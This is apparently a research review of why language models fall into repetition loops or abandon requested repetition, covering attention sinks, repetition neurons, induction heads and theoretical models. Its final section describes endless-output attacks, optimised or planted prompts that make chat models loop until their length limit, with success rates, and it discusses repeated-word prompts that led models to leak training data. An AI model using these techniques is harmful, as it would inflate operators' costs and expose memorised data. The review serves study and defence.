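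Ildiz and colleagues proved that, with two tokens of this kind, the weaker token's expected share of the text shrinks towards zero, although that token never stops appearing. In a simulation with six tokens, one came to dominate within 500 steps. When they prevented any token from following itself, two tokens dominated instead.

So attention can produce self-reinforcement without any repetitive training text. But this model can only output tokens that are already in its prompt, which makes repetition hard to avoid. The more realistic transformers that Pipis and colleagues trained showed self-reinforcement only when their training data included looping examples, so attention evidently doesn't always produce the effect.

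Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, tried to justify treating generation as a Markov chain, in which each word depends only on the one before it. In their analysis, each attention head's output approaches a function of the current token and the overall statistics of the context, so the identities of particular earlier tokens stop mattering. The expected squared error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the length of the text. Generation then approaches an ordinary Markov chain, however many layers the model has. Loops correspond to the chain's attractors, which are single states or short cycles that other states lead into. Xu and Fang suggest that high-inflow words are the ones from which the chain enters an attractor.

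This would support Fu's simplification for long texts, but the proof requires text whose statistics stay stable and whose distant parts are nearly independent. Xu and Fang acknowledge that real prompts may not have stable statistics. Text in an exact loop violates the independence condition, because one cycle is enough to predict the rest. The theorem therefore can't describe a model that is already in a loop, though it might describe how the model approaches one.

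### A census of fixed points

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, from September 2026, applies the idea of attractors to 17 finished models. The procedure gives a model two random tokens, adds its most probable next token, drops the oldest and repeats with the new pair. A path ends at a fixed point if the model starts repeating one token forever. The census used 96 random starts per model and classed a model as a funnel if at least 30% of the paths reached a fixed point and at least 30% ended at the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels.

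The most informative comparison covers models of similar size that all learned from The Pile:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Network | Starts that reached a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 | Transformer | 45.8% |
| RWKV | 430 | Recurrent | 1.0% |
| Mamba | 370 | Recurrent | 1.0% |
| Pythia | 160 | Transformer | 43.2% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 | Transformer | 5.2% |
| RWKV | 169 | Recurrent | 0% |
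| Mamba | 130 | Recurrent | 0% |

Training data and model size therefore do not fully determine the outcome. The broad type of network doesn't either, since GPT-Neo and Pythia are both transformers. The difference persisted at other sizes. Pythia was above 36% from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, while GPT-Neo was at 5.2% or below up to 2.7 billion.

Like the Pythia models, the two larger GPT-Neo models most often ended at the line-break token, but the GPT-Neo models did not keep repeating it. The training data may determine which token the paths reach, while something about the trained network determines whether the model keeps repeating it. The census does not identify what that something is.

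The census also tested the inflow theory on 13 models and found little support for it after accounting for token frequency. In 12 of the models, the most common endpoint was in the top tenth of all tokens for inflow, but common words have high inflow almost automatically. When the census compared each endpoint with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, the endpoint's inflow was unusually high in only one model. The median endpoint was at the 32nd percentile for inflow among these tokens, below the 50th percentile expected by chance.

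This counts against Fu and colleagues' claim that inflow, not frequency, leads to repetition. Results in other languages were less uniform. Endpoints were at the 6th percentile in Spanish and the 16th in Korean. In Japanese they were at the 96th, as the inflow theory would predict.

A fixed point is also only one kind of loop. There are finitely many pairs of tokens, so every path eventually revisits a pair and repeats from there. A model with no fixed points therefore still loops under this procedure, though its cycle may be very long. The three-word chain, for example, would score zero even though it would repeat "and sea" forever.

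The two-token window limits the result further. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) widened it to 16 tokens, and fixed points disappeared in four of six models. The census also used no prompt, and even a short one can reverse the result. In one model, 95% of the starts reached a fixed point without a prompt, 0.5% with a single beginning-of-sequence token, 100% with nine tokens of prose, and none with nine tokens of chat formatting.

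The same prompt can also have opposite effects on different models. Nine tokens from a table of contents raised the share from 21% to 98% in Falcon3-1B and lowered it from 51% to zero in Qwen1.5-1.8B. Vera Zúñiga found no property of the prompts or models that reliably predicted the direction of the effect. The strength of the attention sink at the first token predicted it in only two of five models.

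So the census can't show which chat models will loop in use. It is also observational and generates no ordinary text. Studies of correlation dimension, by contrast, track a model's probabilities over real passages.

### Why one more copy stops making a difference

Theories of repeated input focus on the vector a transformer computes at the last position, because the model predicts the next token from it. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token, such as a run of 200 ones and a run of 201. They proved that, under certain conditions, the difference between the two final vectors shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. They call this representational collapse.

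Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough difference disappears. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, stores numbers just above 1 in steps of 1/128, so 1.003 becomes exactly 1. Once the two stored vectors are identical, the model gives both sequences the same next-token probabilities and can't count the ones correctly in both.

In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the difference came close to the limit of precision after about 50 repeated digits. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied. When Barbero and colleagues put a comma after every third digit, the vectors stayed clearly apart.

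They also gave Gemini 1.5 a run of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. When the sequence reached about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". It did better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. In a transformer, information from an early token can reach the final vector through every later position, so it has many more routes than information from a late token.

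The Gemini test only loosely supports the theory, because the theorem compares sequences that end in the same token. A hint that the answer might not be a one also improved the results considerably, so the network had not always lost information about the zero.

The theorem assumes that information about a token's position fades with distance. Barbero and colleagues show why this assumption matters with two sets of attention scores, one alternating 1, 0, 1, 0 and the other 0, 1, 0, 1. Their attention patterns do not converge, however long the sequence gets. A different way of encoding position might therefore prevent the collapse.

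Collapse may also explain why self-reinforcement levels off. If another copy no longer changes the final vector, it no longer changes the probability of repeating, and the formula for a constant p applies from then on.

### Why the words before the run lose their influence

Yona and colleagues proved a related result for a fixed number of prefix tokens followed by n copies of one token. As n grows, the final vector approaches the one the model would compute for a single copy with nothing before it. The prefix, including any instruction to repeat the word, therefore loses its influence.

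In the simplest case, an attention head gives every token the same score, so a prefix of k tokens followed by n repeated tokens receives k ÷ (k + n) of the attention. A ten-token prefix receives 10/60, or 17%, after 50 repeats and 10/1,010, or 1%, after 1,000.

The rest of the attention goes to the copies. In the first layer, they all contribute the same vector, so their average is that vector, however many there are. A lone token attends only to itself, so it gets the same result. In later layers, the prefix and the earliest copies still differ from the rest, but they make up a smaller share of the sequence as the number of repeats grows. For a single layer, the distance from the lone token's vector is at most a constant times k/n, so doubling the number of repeats halves this bound.

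The proof requires that attention scores stay within fixed limits and that position affect only those scores, not the vectors that attention combines. The LLaMA models meet the second condition, but GPT-2 does not because it adds position information to the token vectors.

Scores don't have to be equal for the theorem to hold, but unequal scores can delay its effect enormously. If each prefix token scores 5 points higher than a copy, softmax gives it e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight:

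| Number of repeats | Prefix share, equal scores | Prefix share, prefix scores 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 1.5% |

The theorem therefore guarantees an eventual result but does not show that a prompt of realistic length will produce it. Yona and colleagues tested that separately by counting how many repeats it took to activate a few "sink neurons" that normally respond to the first token. It took about 450 in LLaMA 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Some tokens, including "dust", did not produce an attention sink in Llama 2 at all.

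The theorem covers only a single repeated token. If the repeated word consists of two tokens, attention averages two different vectors, and the result need not resemble either token alone. This fits the finding of Nasr and colleagues that only single-token words caused divergence.

It may also reconcile divergence with self-reinforcement. Early copies make another copy more likely, but as the run grows, the context loses influence until the model predicts as if the word stood alone at the start of a text, where a second copy is usually unlikely. The theorem cannot confirm this explanation because it does not give the length at which the change should occur.

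### Why neither theory predicts leaked training data

The convergence theorem also applies to a transformer with random weights, which has memorised nothing. It shows that certain inputs become indistinguishable, but what the model writes next depends on its training. A model that predicts as if "poem" stood alone might recite a memorised poem, write a new one or produce nonsense.

The theorem fits one puzzling detail of the ChatGPT leaks, that the repeated word influenced the text that followed. In the limit of many repetitions, the prefix stops influencing the output but the repeated word still does. This could explain why repeating "poem" tended to produce poems, though not why some of them were exact copies.

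Yona and colleagues give a weak example of possible leakage. After 50 copies of "as", Pythia 12B wrote a passage about 3D printing that rephrased a web page in its training data. A paraphrase would fail the usual test, which requires 50 matching tokens.

Theories of loops explain even less about how language models copy training data. Inflow measures how easily a chain returns to a word, and the model of Ildiz and colleagues can only reuse tokens from its own context. Neither includes how often a document appeared in training or how strongly the language model has memorised it. To predict a leak, a theory would need to include these factors and the chance that the language model begins a memorised passage after it stops repeating.

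## Experiments inside the network: copying circuits, repetition neurons and attention sinks

Researchers can test whether part of a network contributes to a failure by changing that part and seeing whether the failure changes too. The most common method is ablation, which sets a component's output to zero. Ablation gives stronger evidence than correlation, because a component can be active during a loop without helping to cause it. But ablating almost any component may disrupt a loop simply by damaging the model, so a good experiment also ablates randomly chosen components for comparison. Ablation can also miss a cause, because if two components do the same job, ablating one may change nothing.

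Most of these experiments alter attention heads or neurons. In each layer, a feed-forward network follows the attention heads and processes each position separately. A neuron is one unit of that network. It adds a fixed vector, scaled by how active the neuron is, to the position's hidden state. The hidden state is the vector that each layer updates and passes on. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons.

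### Neurons that respond to repetition

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a loop begins. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four base models (three English, one Japanese) with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the loop began with its average over the 30 tokens after, and called the neurons with the largest increases repetition neurons. Only a small number of neurons had a large increase, most of them in the last layer and a second group in the middle layers. The top four in Gemma-2B grew more active as the loop went on.

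To test whether these neurons cause loops, Hiraoka and Inui set them to zero in 100 new texts, starting from the point where each text had begun to loop. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, which was more than zeroing random neurons did. When they instead raised the neurons' activations partway through texts that had not looped, more of those texts then looped. In a text about kitchen sink drains, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then copied sentences it had written before the change. This suggests that the neurons promote copying from earlier text.

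Raising the activations of random neurons also produced many loops, though fewer, so almost any disturbance may push a network into repetition. Hiraoka and Inui estimate that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem and leave the rest unexplained. The estimate assumes that each loop has one cause. If another component can also keep a loop going, ablating the repetition neurons would not stop it, even though they contributed to it.

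### What happens without induction heads

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, ablated both neurons and induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the heads, they gave the model random sequences of 50 tokens, each sequence repeated four times, and measured how strongly each head attended to the earlier copy of the token that should come next. They then ablated the heads in 100 texts that looped under greedy decoding, at the point where each loop began.

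Ablating the highest-scoring 3% of heads sharply reduced looping. But ablating random heads also reduced it somewhat, and ablating a larger share of the high-scoring heads brought some loops back. If induction heads simply caused loops, removing more of them should not have made looping worse. Doan and colleagues also found that removing these heads easily broke the model's output in other tests, so general damage may explain part of both results.

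The same heads also help with in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. In one test, the model saw ten labelled sequences and had to decide whether another one, such as "XHXH", followed a pattern. The table gives the change in the share of patterned sequences it labelled correctly, across five tasks. The neuron figures are for 250 ablated neurons.

| Ablated components | Effect on loops | Change in patterns recognised (percentage points) |
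|---|---|---|
| Top 3% of induction heads | Sharp fall | −53 to −77 |
| Repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers | Up to 40% fewer | −38 to −68 |
| Repetition neurons in the middle fifth of the layers | Fewer | −2 to −7 |

The middle-layer neurons therefore look like the best target for reducing loops. Ablating them also changed translation quality by less than one point on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, while ablating the late-layer neurons lowered it by 3.6 to 12 points. None of these tests required the model to repeat something on purpose, so they don't show whether it still could after ablation.

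Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate the repetition neurons, which make the model write another copy. Their main evidence is that ablating both did more damage than ablating either alone, cutting pattern recognition by over 90% on three of the five tasks. But ablating both could also do more damage if the two worked independently. A more informative test would be to ablate only the heads and check whether the neurons stop responding to repetition. The positions of the heads and neurons give mixed support for the proposal. In Gemma-2B, induction heads are most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in the last layer, so the heads mostly come before the neurons, as the proposal requires. In Pythia and Llama, Hiraoka and Inui found no strong alignment between the two.

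The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless presents this order as an ablation finding. It also relies on a theory in Wang and Yin's *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (2025), which holds that induction heads cause loops by crowding out the other heads' influence on the next token. Wang and Yin withdrew that paper in December 2025, so it shouldn't count as evidence.

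*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a model whose training discouraged induction-style copying. The model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating sequences. The experiment measured correct copying rather than loops, but it suggests that preventing loops this way would make a model worse at repeating something when asked.

### One loop, two processes

Two loops can contain the same words and still depend on different parts of the network. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested this on Pythia models, mainly the 1.4-billion-parameter model. They gave it the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and decoded greedily. The model looped on 82% of them. For each loop, they wrote a second prompt containing only two copies of the looping phrase. Both prompts led to the same output, so the output could not explain any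 difference inside the model.

After natural text, the model gave the looping tokens a high probability from the first cycle. After the bare copies, the probability started much lower and rose steeply once the context held two copies, but it ended near certainty in both cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Mahaut and Franzon chose natural prompts that led to these loops, so the looping tokens were already the most probable ones.

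The differences between attention heads are harder to explain that way. Mahaut and Franzon estimated how strongly each head favoured the token that would continue the loop over the most likely token that would end it. Two heads supported the loop in both conditions, but after natural text they reached full strength about two cycles later, when the model had already written two copies itself. Another head supported the loop after natural text and opposed it after the bare copies. Most heads supported the loop after natural text, but only a few did after the bare copies.

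A loop in ordinary text may therefore start without the copying heads and involve them only once there is something to copy. This would help explain why ablating one group of components reduces loops without eliminating them. It is also consistent with the survey's description of a second kind of repetition, which appears very early in training, uses no dedicated circuit, and concentrates attention on uninformative tokens such as line breaks.

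The two kinds also responded differently to nucleus sampling. When the prompt already held several cycles, the bare-copy version usually kept producing the same phrase, even when sampling allowed many alternatives. The natural version kept repeating but often switched to a different phrase, a change that a detector tracking one particular phrase could miss.

Mahaut and Franzon did not ablate anything, so they showed that different heads are active in the two conditions but not that those heads are necessary. The difference may also depend on model size, since the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, relied on the same two heads in both conditions.

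### Impasses in reasoning models

Duan and colleagues studied how loops begin and persist in models that write out long reasoning. Their benchmark, LoopBench, has 100 problems of each of seven types. Three types are arithmetic (square roots, long division and Newton's method), and the others are the Tower of Hanoi, path planning, logical paradoxes, and puzzles about who is telling the truth. GPT-5 wrote the problems, and Duan and colleagues kept those that needed many steps. They capped answers at 500 digits so that they could tell a long calculation from an endless one. They also told the models not to skip any step, which probably encouraged repetitive output.

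A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped most often, on 62% of the problems. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1 looped on 15%, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier family looped on 50%. Size and distillation alone therefore do not explain the rates.

Loops of whole statements tended to follow an impasse, where the model could not find the next step but kept generating attempts. A typical sentence before a loop was "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try". Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping responses with 50 that did not loop, and found that words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually frequent just before a loop and drew an unusually large share of attention. They conclude that this attention drives the loop. But a stuck model will write "But" and "Wait" more often, so the words and the loop could both result from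 the impasse. This explanation would fit the toy experiments of Pipis and colleagues, in which a model that had not learned the hard step kept choosing the easy step back to the start.

Loops of digits usually began differently, during calculations that correctly produce repeated digits. For instance, the zeros at the start of a small decimal can fill the recent text until another zero becomes the obvious continuation. Such loops can start without reflection or reasoning training, which may be why base models produce them about as often as reasoning models.

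To explain why the loops persist, Duan and colleagues measured where a 14-billion-parameter model attended. Most attention went to the start of the text, where the attention sink is, and to the last 128 tokens, a pattern they call V-shaped. Those recent tokens are varied during ordinary reasoning, but a loop fills them with copies. The model then attends mainly to the copies, which makes another copy more likely, and its attention to them keeps growing.

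This account of self-reinforcement is plausible, but it rests on observation alone. Duan and colleagues didn't test whether the model would leave the loop if its attention to the recent copies were blocked. The closest intervention is Li and colleagues' training experiment, in which hiding repeated words from attention greatly reduced loops. But that experiment changed what small models learned, rather than how an already trained reasoning model behaves.

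The model's hidden states also changed, with the vectors for the same token becoming almost identical from one cycle to the next. Simple classifiers could tell looping passages from normal ones from these states with at least 99% accuracy. This isn't surprising, because the text was already repeating and an n-gram count would show that too. Hidden states are more useful if they change before the words repeat, and the early-warning detector in the same paper is meant to use such changes.

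### How a repeated word becomes an attention sink

The best evidence on divergence comes from Yona and colleagues, who traced the problem to the circuit that creates attention sinks. They worked mainly on Llama 2 7B and found similar circuits in three other open models.

The circuit begins in the first attention layer, which distinguishes the first token from all the others. Llama 2 has no signal that directly gives a token's absolute position, but the first token can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it. The relevant heads in this layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, so every later token picks up information from other tokens. The layer's outputs for first tokens and later tokens therefore fall into two separate groups, and Yona and colleagues found a single neuron that separates them perfectly.

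In an early layer, one or two other neurons, which Yona and colleagues call sink neurons, respond to this mark by adding very large values to the first token's hidden state. This greatly increases the hidden state's norm (its length as a vector). Later layers then attend heavily to that position, so it becomes the sink.

The first layer detects a token that has received no information from any different token, rather than the first position itself. According to the convergence theorem in the previous section, its output for a copy late in a long run is almost the same as for a lone token. After enough repeats, the layer therefore marks the copies as if they were first tokens, the sink neurons fire, and later layers give the copies abnormally high attention.

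The table sets the repeat counts from the previous section beside the sink neurons in each model:

| Model | Repeats needed | Sink neurons | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 450 | 1 | Third |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | Second |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 | Second |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | Second |

Yona and colleagues ablated the sink neurons while the models processed long runs of repeated tokens, to check that these neurons cause the large norms. The norms fell sharply for both the repeated tokens and the true first token, so the same neurons produce the large norms in both cases. The experiment did not measure whether the models kept repeating the word.

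Ablating the neurons permanently would also remove the normal sink, which seems to help models write fluently. Yona and colleagues designed a more selective patch. It reads a sink neuron's activation at the second token of the input, where the neuron should be nearly inactive, and uses that value at every later position. Only the first token can then become a sink.

The examples come from LLaMA 7B. Without the patch, a prompt full of the word "poem" led the model to write about rhymes or American history. With the patch, the model kept repeating "company" as the prompt instructed. These few examples are the main evidence that the sinks cause divergence. A stronger test would count how often the model diverged with and without the patch over hundreds of words.

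The patch had little effect on five standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Llama 2's scores changed by −0.18 to +0.97 points. LLaMA's largest change was a loss of 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Yona and colleagues describe the differences as negligible, which is fair for Llama 2. Mistral lost 0.48 to 1.11 points on each of the five tests, so the patch may cause a small but real drop in that model's performance.

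Yona and colleagues acknowledge that some tokens never become sinks and that the link to leaked training data is unexplained. They also note that the details of the first layer's behaviour were specific to Llama 2, and that the patch doesn't remove the underlying difficulty that transformers of this type have with long repeats. Inputs without exact repetition can reach the same internal state, they found, so a filter that only counts repeated tokens would miss them.

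### Is position encoding responsible for sinks?

If attention sinks arose from how a model represents position, developers might prevent divergence by representing position differently. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether sinks arise this way because they examined different kinds of model.

In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested five models that use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes position by rotating the vectors that heads compare to compute attention. They gave the first token the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. In Llama 2 7B, the share of heads that sent more than 30% of their attention to the first token hardly changed, from 93.1% to 92.7%. The share did not fall substantially in the other four models either.

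They then forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, as the first token always does. In Llama 2, this raised the share of heads with a sink at that position from under 1% to 84%. The share rose to between 47% and 74% in three other models, but to only 15% in Mistral. This is good causal evidence for the first step of the circuit that Yona and colleagues described. A token anywhere in the text can become a sink because it receives no information from other tokens.

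Kiya and colleagues also used sequences of 64 identical tokens with nothing before them. In Llama-3.2-3B, extremely large activations appeared at every position, but a single different token near the start made them subside at later positions. Two other models behaved similarly, and the remaining two gave weaker results that depended on the input. This may explain why Yona and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of repeats, since the copies had to outweigh the other tokens that came before the repeated word in their inputs.

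In GPT-2, by contrast, position encoding does drive the sink. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that later tokens normally sent 56.3% of their attention to the first position. Replacing the first position's vector with the second's reduced this to 1.7%, while erasing the first token's identity but keeping its position vector left it at 56.1%. Other models lack parts of this circuit and still have sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks in different ways.

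Neither study measured whether a model would abandon a repetition task. This matters because the explanation from Yona and colleagues should not transfer directly to GPT-2, whose position vectors make each copy of a word slightly different. Meta's OPT models also add position vectors to their tokens, yet the 1.3-billion-parameter version diverged in tests by Nasr and colleagues, though less than half as often as a similar-sized Pythia model, which uses RoPE. Divergence may therefore have more than one cause.

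### Repeated blocks in a prompt

Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, studied the effect of much shorter repeats on a model's predictions, using prompts with up to 30 copies of a noun. Immediately after the copies, the noun's probability rose with each added copy and levelled off at about 20 copies, broadly consistent with self-reinforcement. When a new clause separated the copies from the measured position, the probability first rose and then fell as copies were added. For Qwen2.5-14B, it peaked at 0.223 with three copies and was 0.065 with 30.

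In all 13 models, the probability for individual words was lower at 30 copies than at its peak, by an average of 14% to 73% across models. Each copy received less attention as the number of copies grew, although the whole block of copies received more in the models that generate text from left to right. So repetition can make the next copy more likely while weakening the word's influence on later text.

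This isn't divergence, because the models were not performing a repetition task and 30 copies are far fewer than the 450 or more that activated the sink neurons. Wang notes a resemblance to attention sinks but does not claim the mechanism is the same.

### Architectures with weaker sinks

Some newer architectures reduce sinks, usually to help models handle long texts. In gated attention, a small gate can scale down a head's output, so a head with nothing useful to gather doesn't have to attend to the first token. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite an earlier experiment on a 15-billion-parameter model in which gating cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activations from about 1,053 to about 94.

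Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce this effect in their own models, but those had only about a million parameters. They measured sinks, large activations and how well the models recalled facts from different parts of the context, but not divergence.

Gated models would still be a good way to test Yona and colleagues' explanation. If sinks on repeated tokens cause divergence, large gated models should repeat a word for much longer than comparable models without gates. One variant of gating reduced the large activations but left 30.1% of attention on the first token. Comparing that variant with the full version could show whether divergence depends on the activations or on the attention.

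### Whether loops and divergence share a mechanism

The evidence suggests that loops and divergence have different main mechanisms. Loops persist because copying circuits and recent text keep making the next copy more likely. Divergence seems to occur, at least in the Llama models, when a circuit that marks the first token responds to a long run of identical tokens. When a user asks a model to repeat a word forever, the copying circuits should help it comply, but the first-token circuit should eventually make it stop repeating.

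They also differ in the length of the repeated phrase. In the two larger Pythia models that Mahaut and Franzon studied, loops averaged about 25 tokens per cycle. Like a repeated word of two or three tokens, such a loop shouldn't activate the sink neurons.

Both failures can still occur in one response. In one of the LLaMA examples from Yona and colleagues, the model stopped repeating "poem", began a passage about the United States in the nineteenth century, and then repeated the same few sentences about industrialisation and population growth. So the model could still loop after the failure that ended the first repetition.

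No study discussed here tested both failures by altering the same components in one model. If the separate explanations for them are right, the sink patch should make a model repeat a single word for longer but have little effect on ordinary loops of phrases. Ablating induction heads should reduce those loops but make the model abandon a requested repetition sooner. If the patch also stopped ordinary loops, the two failures would have more in common than the present evidence suggests.

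## Prompts optimised to keep a model generating

Some people trigger loops on purpose. An endless-output attack uses an input designed to keep a model writing until it reaches its length limit. Attackers use these inputs to run up somebody else's computing bill or slow down their service, not to extract training data or forbidden answers.

### What an endless answer costs

Suppose an assistant normally answers in 300 tokens and its operator has set a limit of 30,000. An attack that pushes an answer to the limit makes it 100 times as long. At an illustrative price of $1.50 per million output tokens, a thousand such answers cost $45 instead of 45 cents. At 50 tokens per second, each one takes ten minutes instead of six seconds. If only 1% of requests are attacks, the average answer grows from 300 to 597 tokens, so the operator's output bill roughly doubles.

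*LoopLLM* (2025), the extended version of a paper on a looping attack, measured the time and energy four open models used on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. Both grew almost in proportion to output length and barely changed with input length, because a model processes its input in parallel but generates its output one token at a time.

An attacker who pays by the token mostly wastes their own money, so the attack makes more sense against a free service or a company that pays for the model behind its public chatbot. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds that an attacker could plant the input in a document that somebody else's model will read.

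These attacks may barely slow responses for other users. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on modern serving software, with LoopLLM attacks making up 50 to 75% of requests. Ordinary users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer. Such software admits a new request as soon as another finishes, so a long answer occupies one slot without holding up the queue.

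This protection fails once long answers fill the server's memory. That may be why Miao and colleagues got a different result on their test server, where the wait for a first token at least doubled when 10% of requests were attacks. The main harm is therefore cost, unless the server is short of memory.

### When a loop can never end

*Inducing Overthink* (2026) traces attacks that keep a model generating back to the "sponge examples" of 2021, which raised the energy use and delay of translation services by up to 6,000 times. A language model normally stops when it generates an end token, and many later attacks tried to make that token less probable. A loop can do this without targeting the end token, because self-reinforcement makes the tokens in the cycle more probable and all others less probable.

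Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2025), in *Non-Halting Queries*, worked out when a loop must last forever. Their analysis uses cyclic fixed points, which are sequences of tokens that lead the model back to the same sequence. Suppose a model can read only the most recent w tokens, its context window, and it writes b tokens before entering a cycle of c tokens. Under greedy decoding, the output never ends if and only if the cycle is still unbroken after b + c + w tokens.

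For example, suppose a model with a window of six tokens outputs "wind and sea and sea and sea and sea". Here b is 1 and c is 2, so the output has to reach nine tokens. After seven tokens, the window contains "and sea and sea and sea", and two tokens later it contains the same words again. Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input, so the model must repeat "and sea" forever.

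The theorem assumes that the window keeps sliding forward, but commercial services cut replies off. GPT-4o's replies stopped at 4,096 tokens, although its window held 128,000, so for that model "non-halting" means only that the reply was still repeating at the limit. Sampling also removes the guarantee, because any token the decoding rule allows will turn up eventually. In one experiment at temperature 1, only about four in ten attempts started a loop. Hammouri and colleagues still saw loops persist at that temperature even when they allowed more than 250,000 tokens of output.

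Base models began looping almost at once when their input repeated a token a few times. Chat models were harder to trap, so the researchers used a request that led the model to write the repeated text itself. They tested 14 models in all, and tried 100 random words on five of them at temperature zero:

| Model | Words that caused a loop | Average repeats needed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 6 |
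| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 685 |

These models are now about two years old. Small changes in wording could also stop the request from working, so a low rate may partly reflect a prompt that didn't suit the model.

### LoopLLM: getting the model to repeat itself

Li, Liu and colleagues (*LoopLLM*, 2026) tested why repetition in a prompt is not enough to make a chat model loop. When they put between 1 and 50 copies of a phrase in the user's turn, the entropy of the reply hardly changed. When they put the copies in the model's turn, as if it had already written them, a few brought entropy close to zero. Chat training apparently teaches a model not to continue the user's repetition but leaves it prone to continuing its own.

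Users can't normally write the model's part of the conversation, so the researchers looked for a short addition to an ordinary request that made the model more likely to write a chosen cycle of tokens. They found it using a computer search with full access to the model. The table compares the single-token version with LLMEffiChecker, the strongest earlier attack they tested, which tries to delay the end token. Lengths are averages in tokens.

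| Model | Length limit | Normal reply | Earlier attack | LoopLLM | Requests counted as successes for LoopLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 8,192 | 298 | 1,497 | 7,439 | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 353 | 1,486 | 3,892 | 94% |
| GLM-4 9B | 4,096 | 188 | 1,219 | 3,730 | 90% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2,048 | 233 | 815 | 1,507 | 68% |
| StableLM 3B | 1,024 | 222 | 619 | 712 | 46% |

The last column uses a lenient standard, since a request counted as a success if at least three of 16 attempts reached the limit. The average lengths are stronger evidence. Llama 2 13B's replies became 25 times as long on average, so nearly all of them must have reached the limit or come close.

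Engorgio, another earlier attack, did little better than no attack on the chat models, but it was designed for plain text continuation. Without the chat format, it succeeded on 74% of requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with 100% for LoopLLM.

Attackers can't inspect most commercial models, so it matters whether an input optimised on one model works on another. Inputs that Li, Liu and colleagues optimised on two sizes of Llama 3 succeeded on 43% of requests to DeepSeek-V3 and 37% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The earlier attack succeeded on 3% and 2%. But the average reply grew less than threefold, from 341 to 927 tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and from 437 to 894 in Gemini.

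Newer open models differ widely in how often these prompts make them loop. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that LoopLLM inputs made GLM-4.7-Flash loop in every test case, but did not make QwQ-32B or Qwen3.6-27B loop in any.

### Looping and excessive reconsideration

An answer can run on without repeating its wording. Zhang and colleagues sorted the responses of five open reasoning models into four kinds, partly by counting how often a model went back to check, correct or restart earlier work. They did not sort the responses by whether the answer was correct.

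| Kind of response | Reconsiderations | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | None | One line of working leads to an answer |
| Effective reflection | 1 to 5 | Checks and corrections advance the solution |
| Excessive reflection | More than 5 | The model already has a possible answer but keeps returning to the same doubts in new words |
| Persistent looping | Any number | The same wording recurs until the length limit |

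A response counted as a loop only if it reached the length limit and its most common run of two, three or four tokens took up at least twice the share of the text that the most common run does in normal responses. Doubling is a low bar, so much of the test's strictness comes from the length requirement.

In a clear example of excessive reflection, GLM-4.7-Flash correctly calculated that a bag of sweets weighed 2,600 grams, then kept generating text about whether the user had miscopied a number, whether there were fewer apples, and whether the bag itself weighed something. It stopped on its own after 2,583 tokens.

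The researchers also measured attention, in one case by taking the tokens that occur in both the prompt and the reply and comparing how the model divides its attention among them in each place. A score of 1 means the two patterns are identical. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the score averaged 0.81 for direct answers and 0.71 for effective reflection, but 0.39 for loops and 0.12 for excessive reflection. Excessive reflection scored lower than normal reasoning in all five models. But loops in GLM-4.7-Flash scored only slightly lower than effective reflection, averaging 0.75 compared with 0.81.

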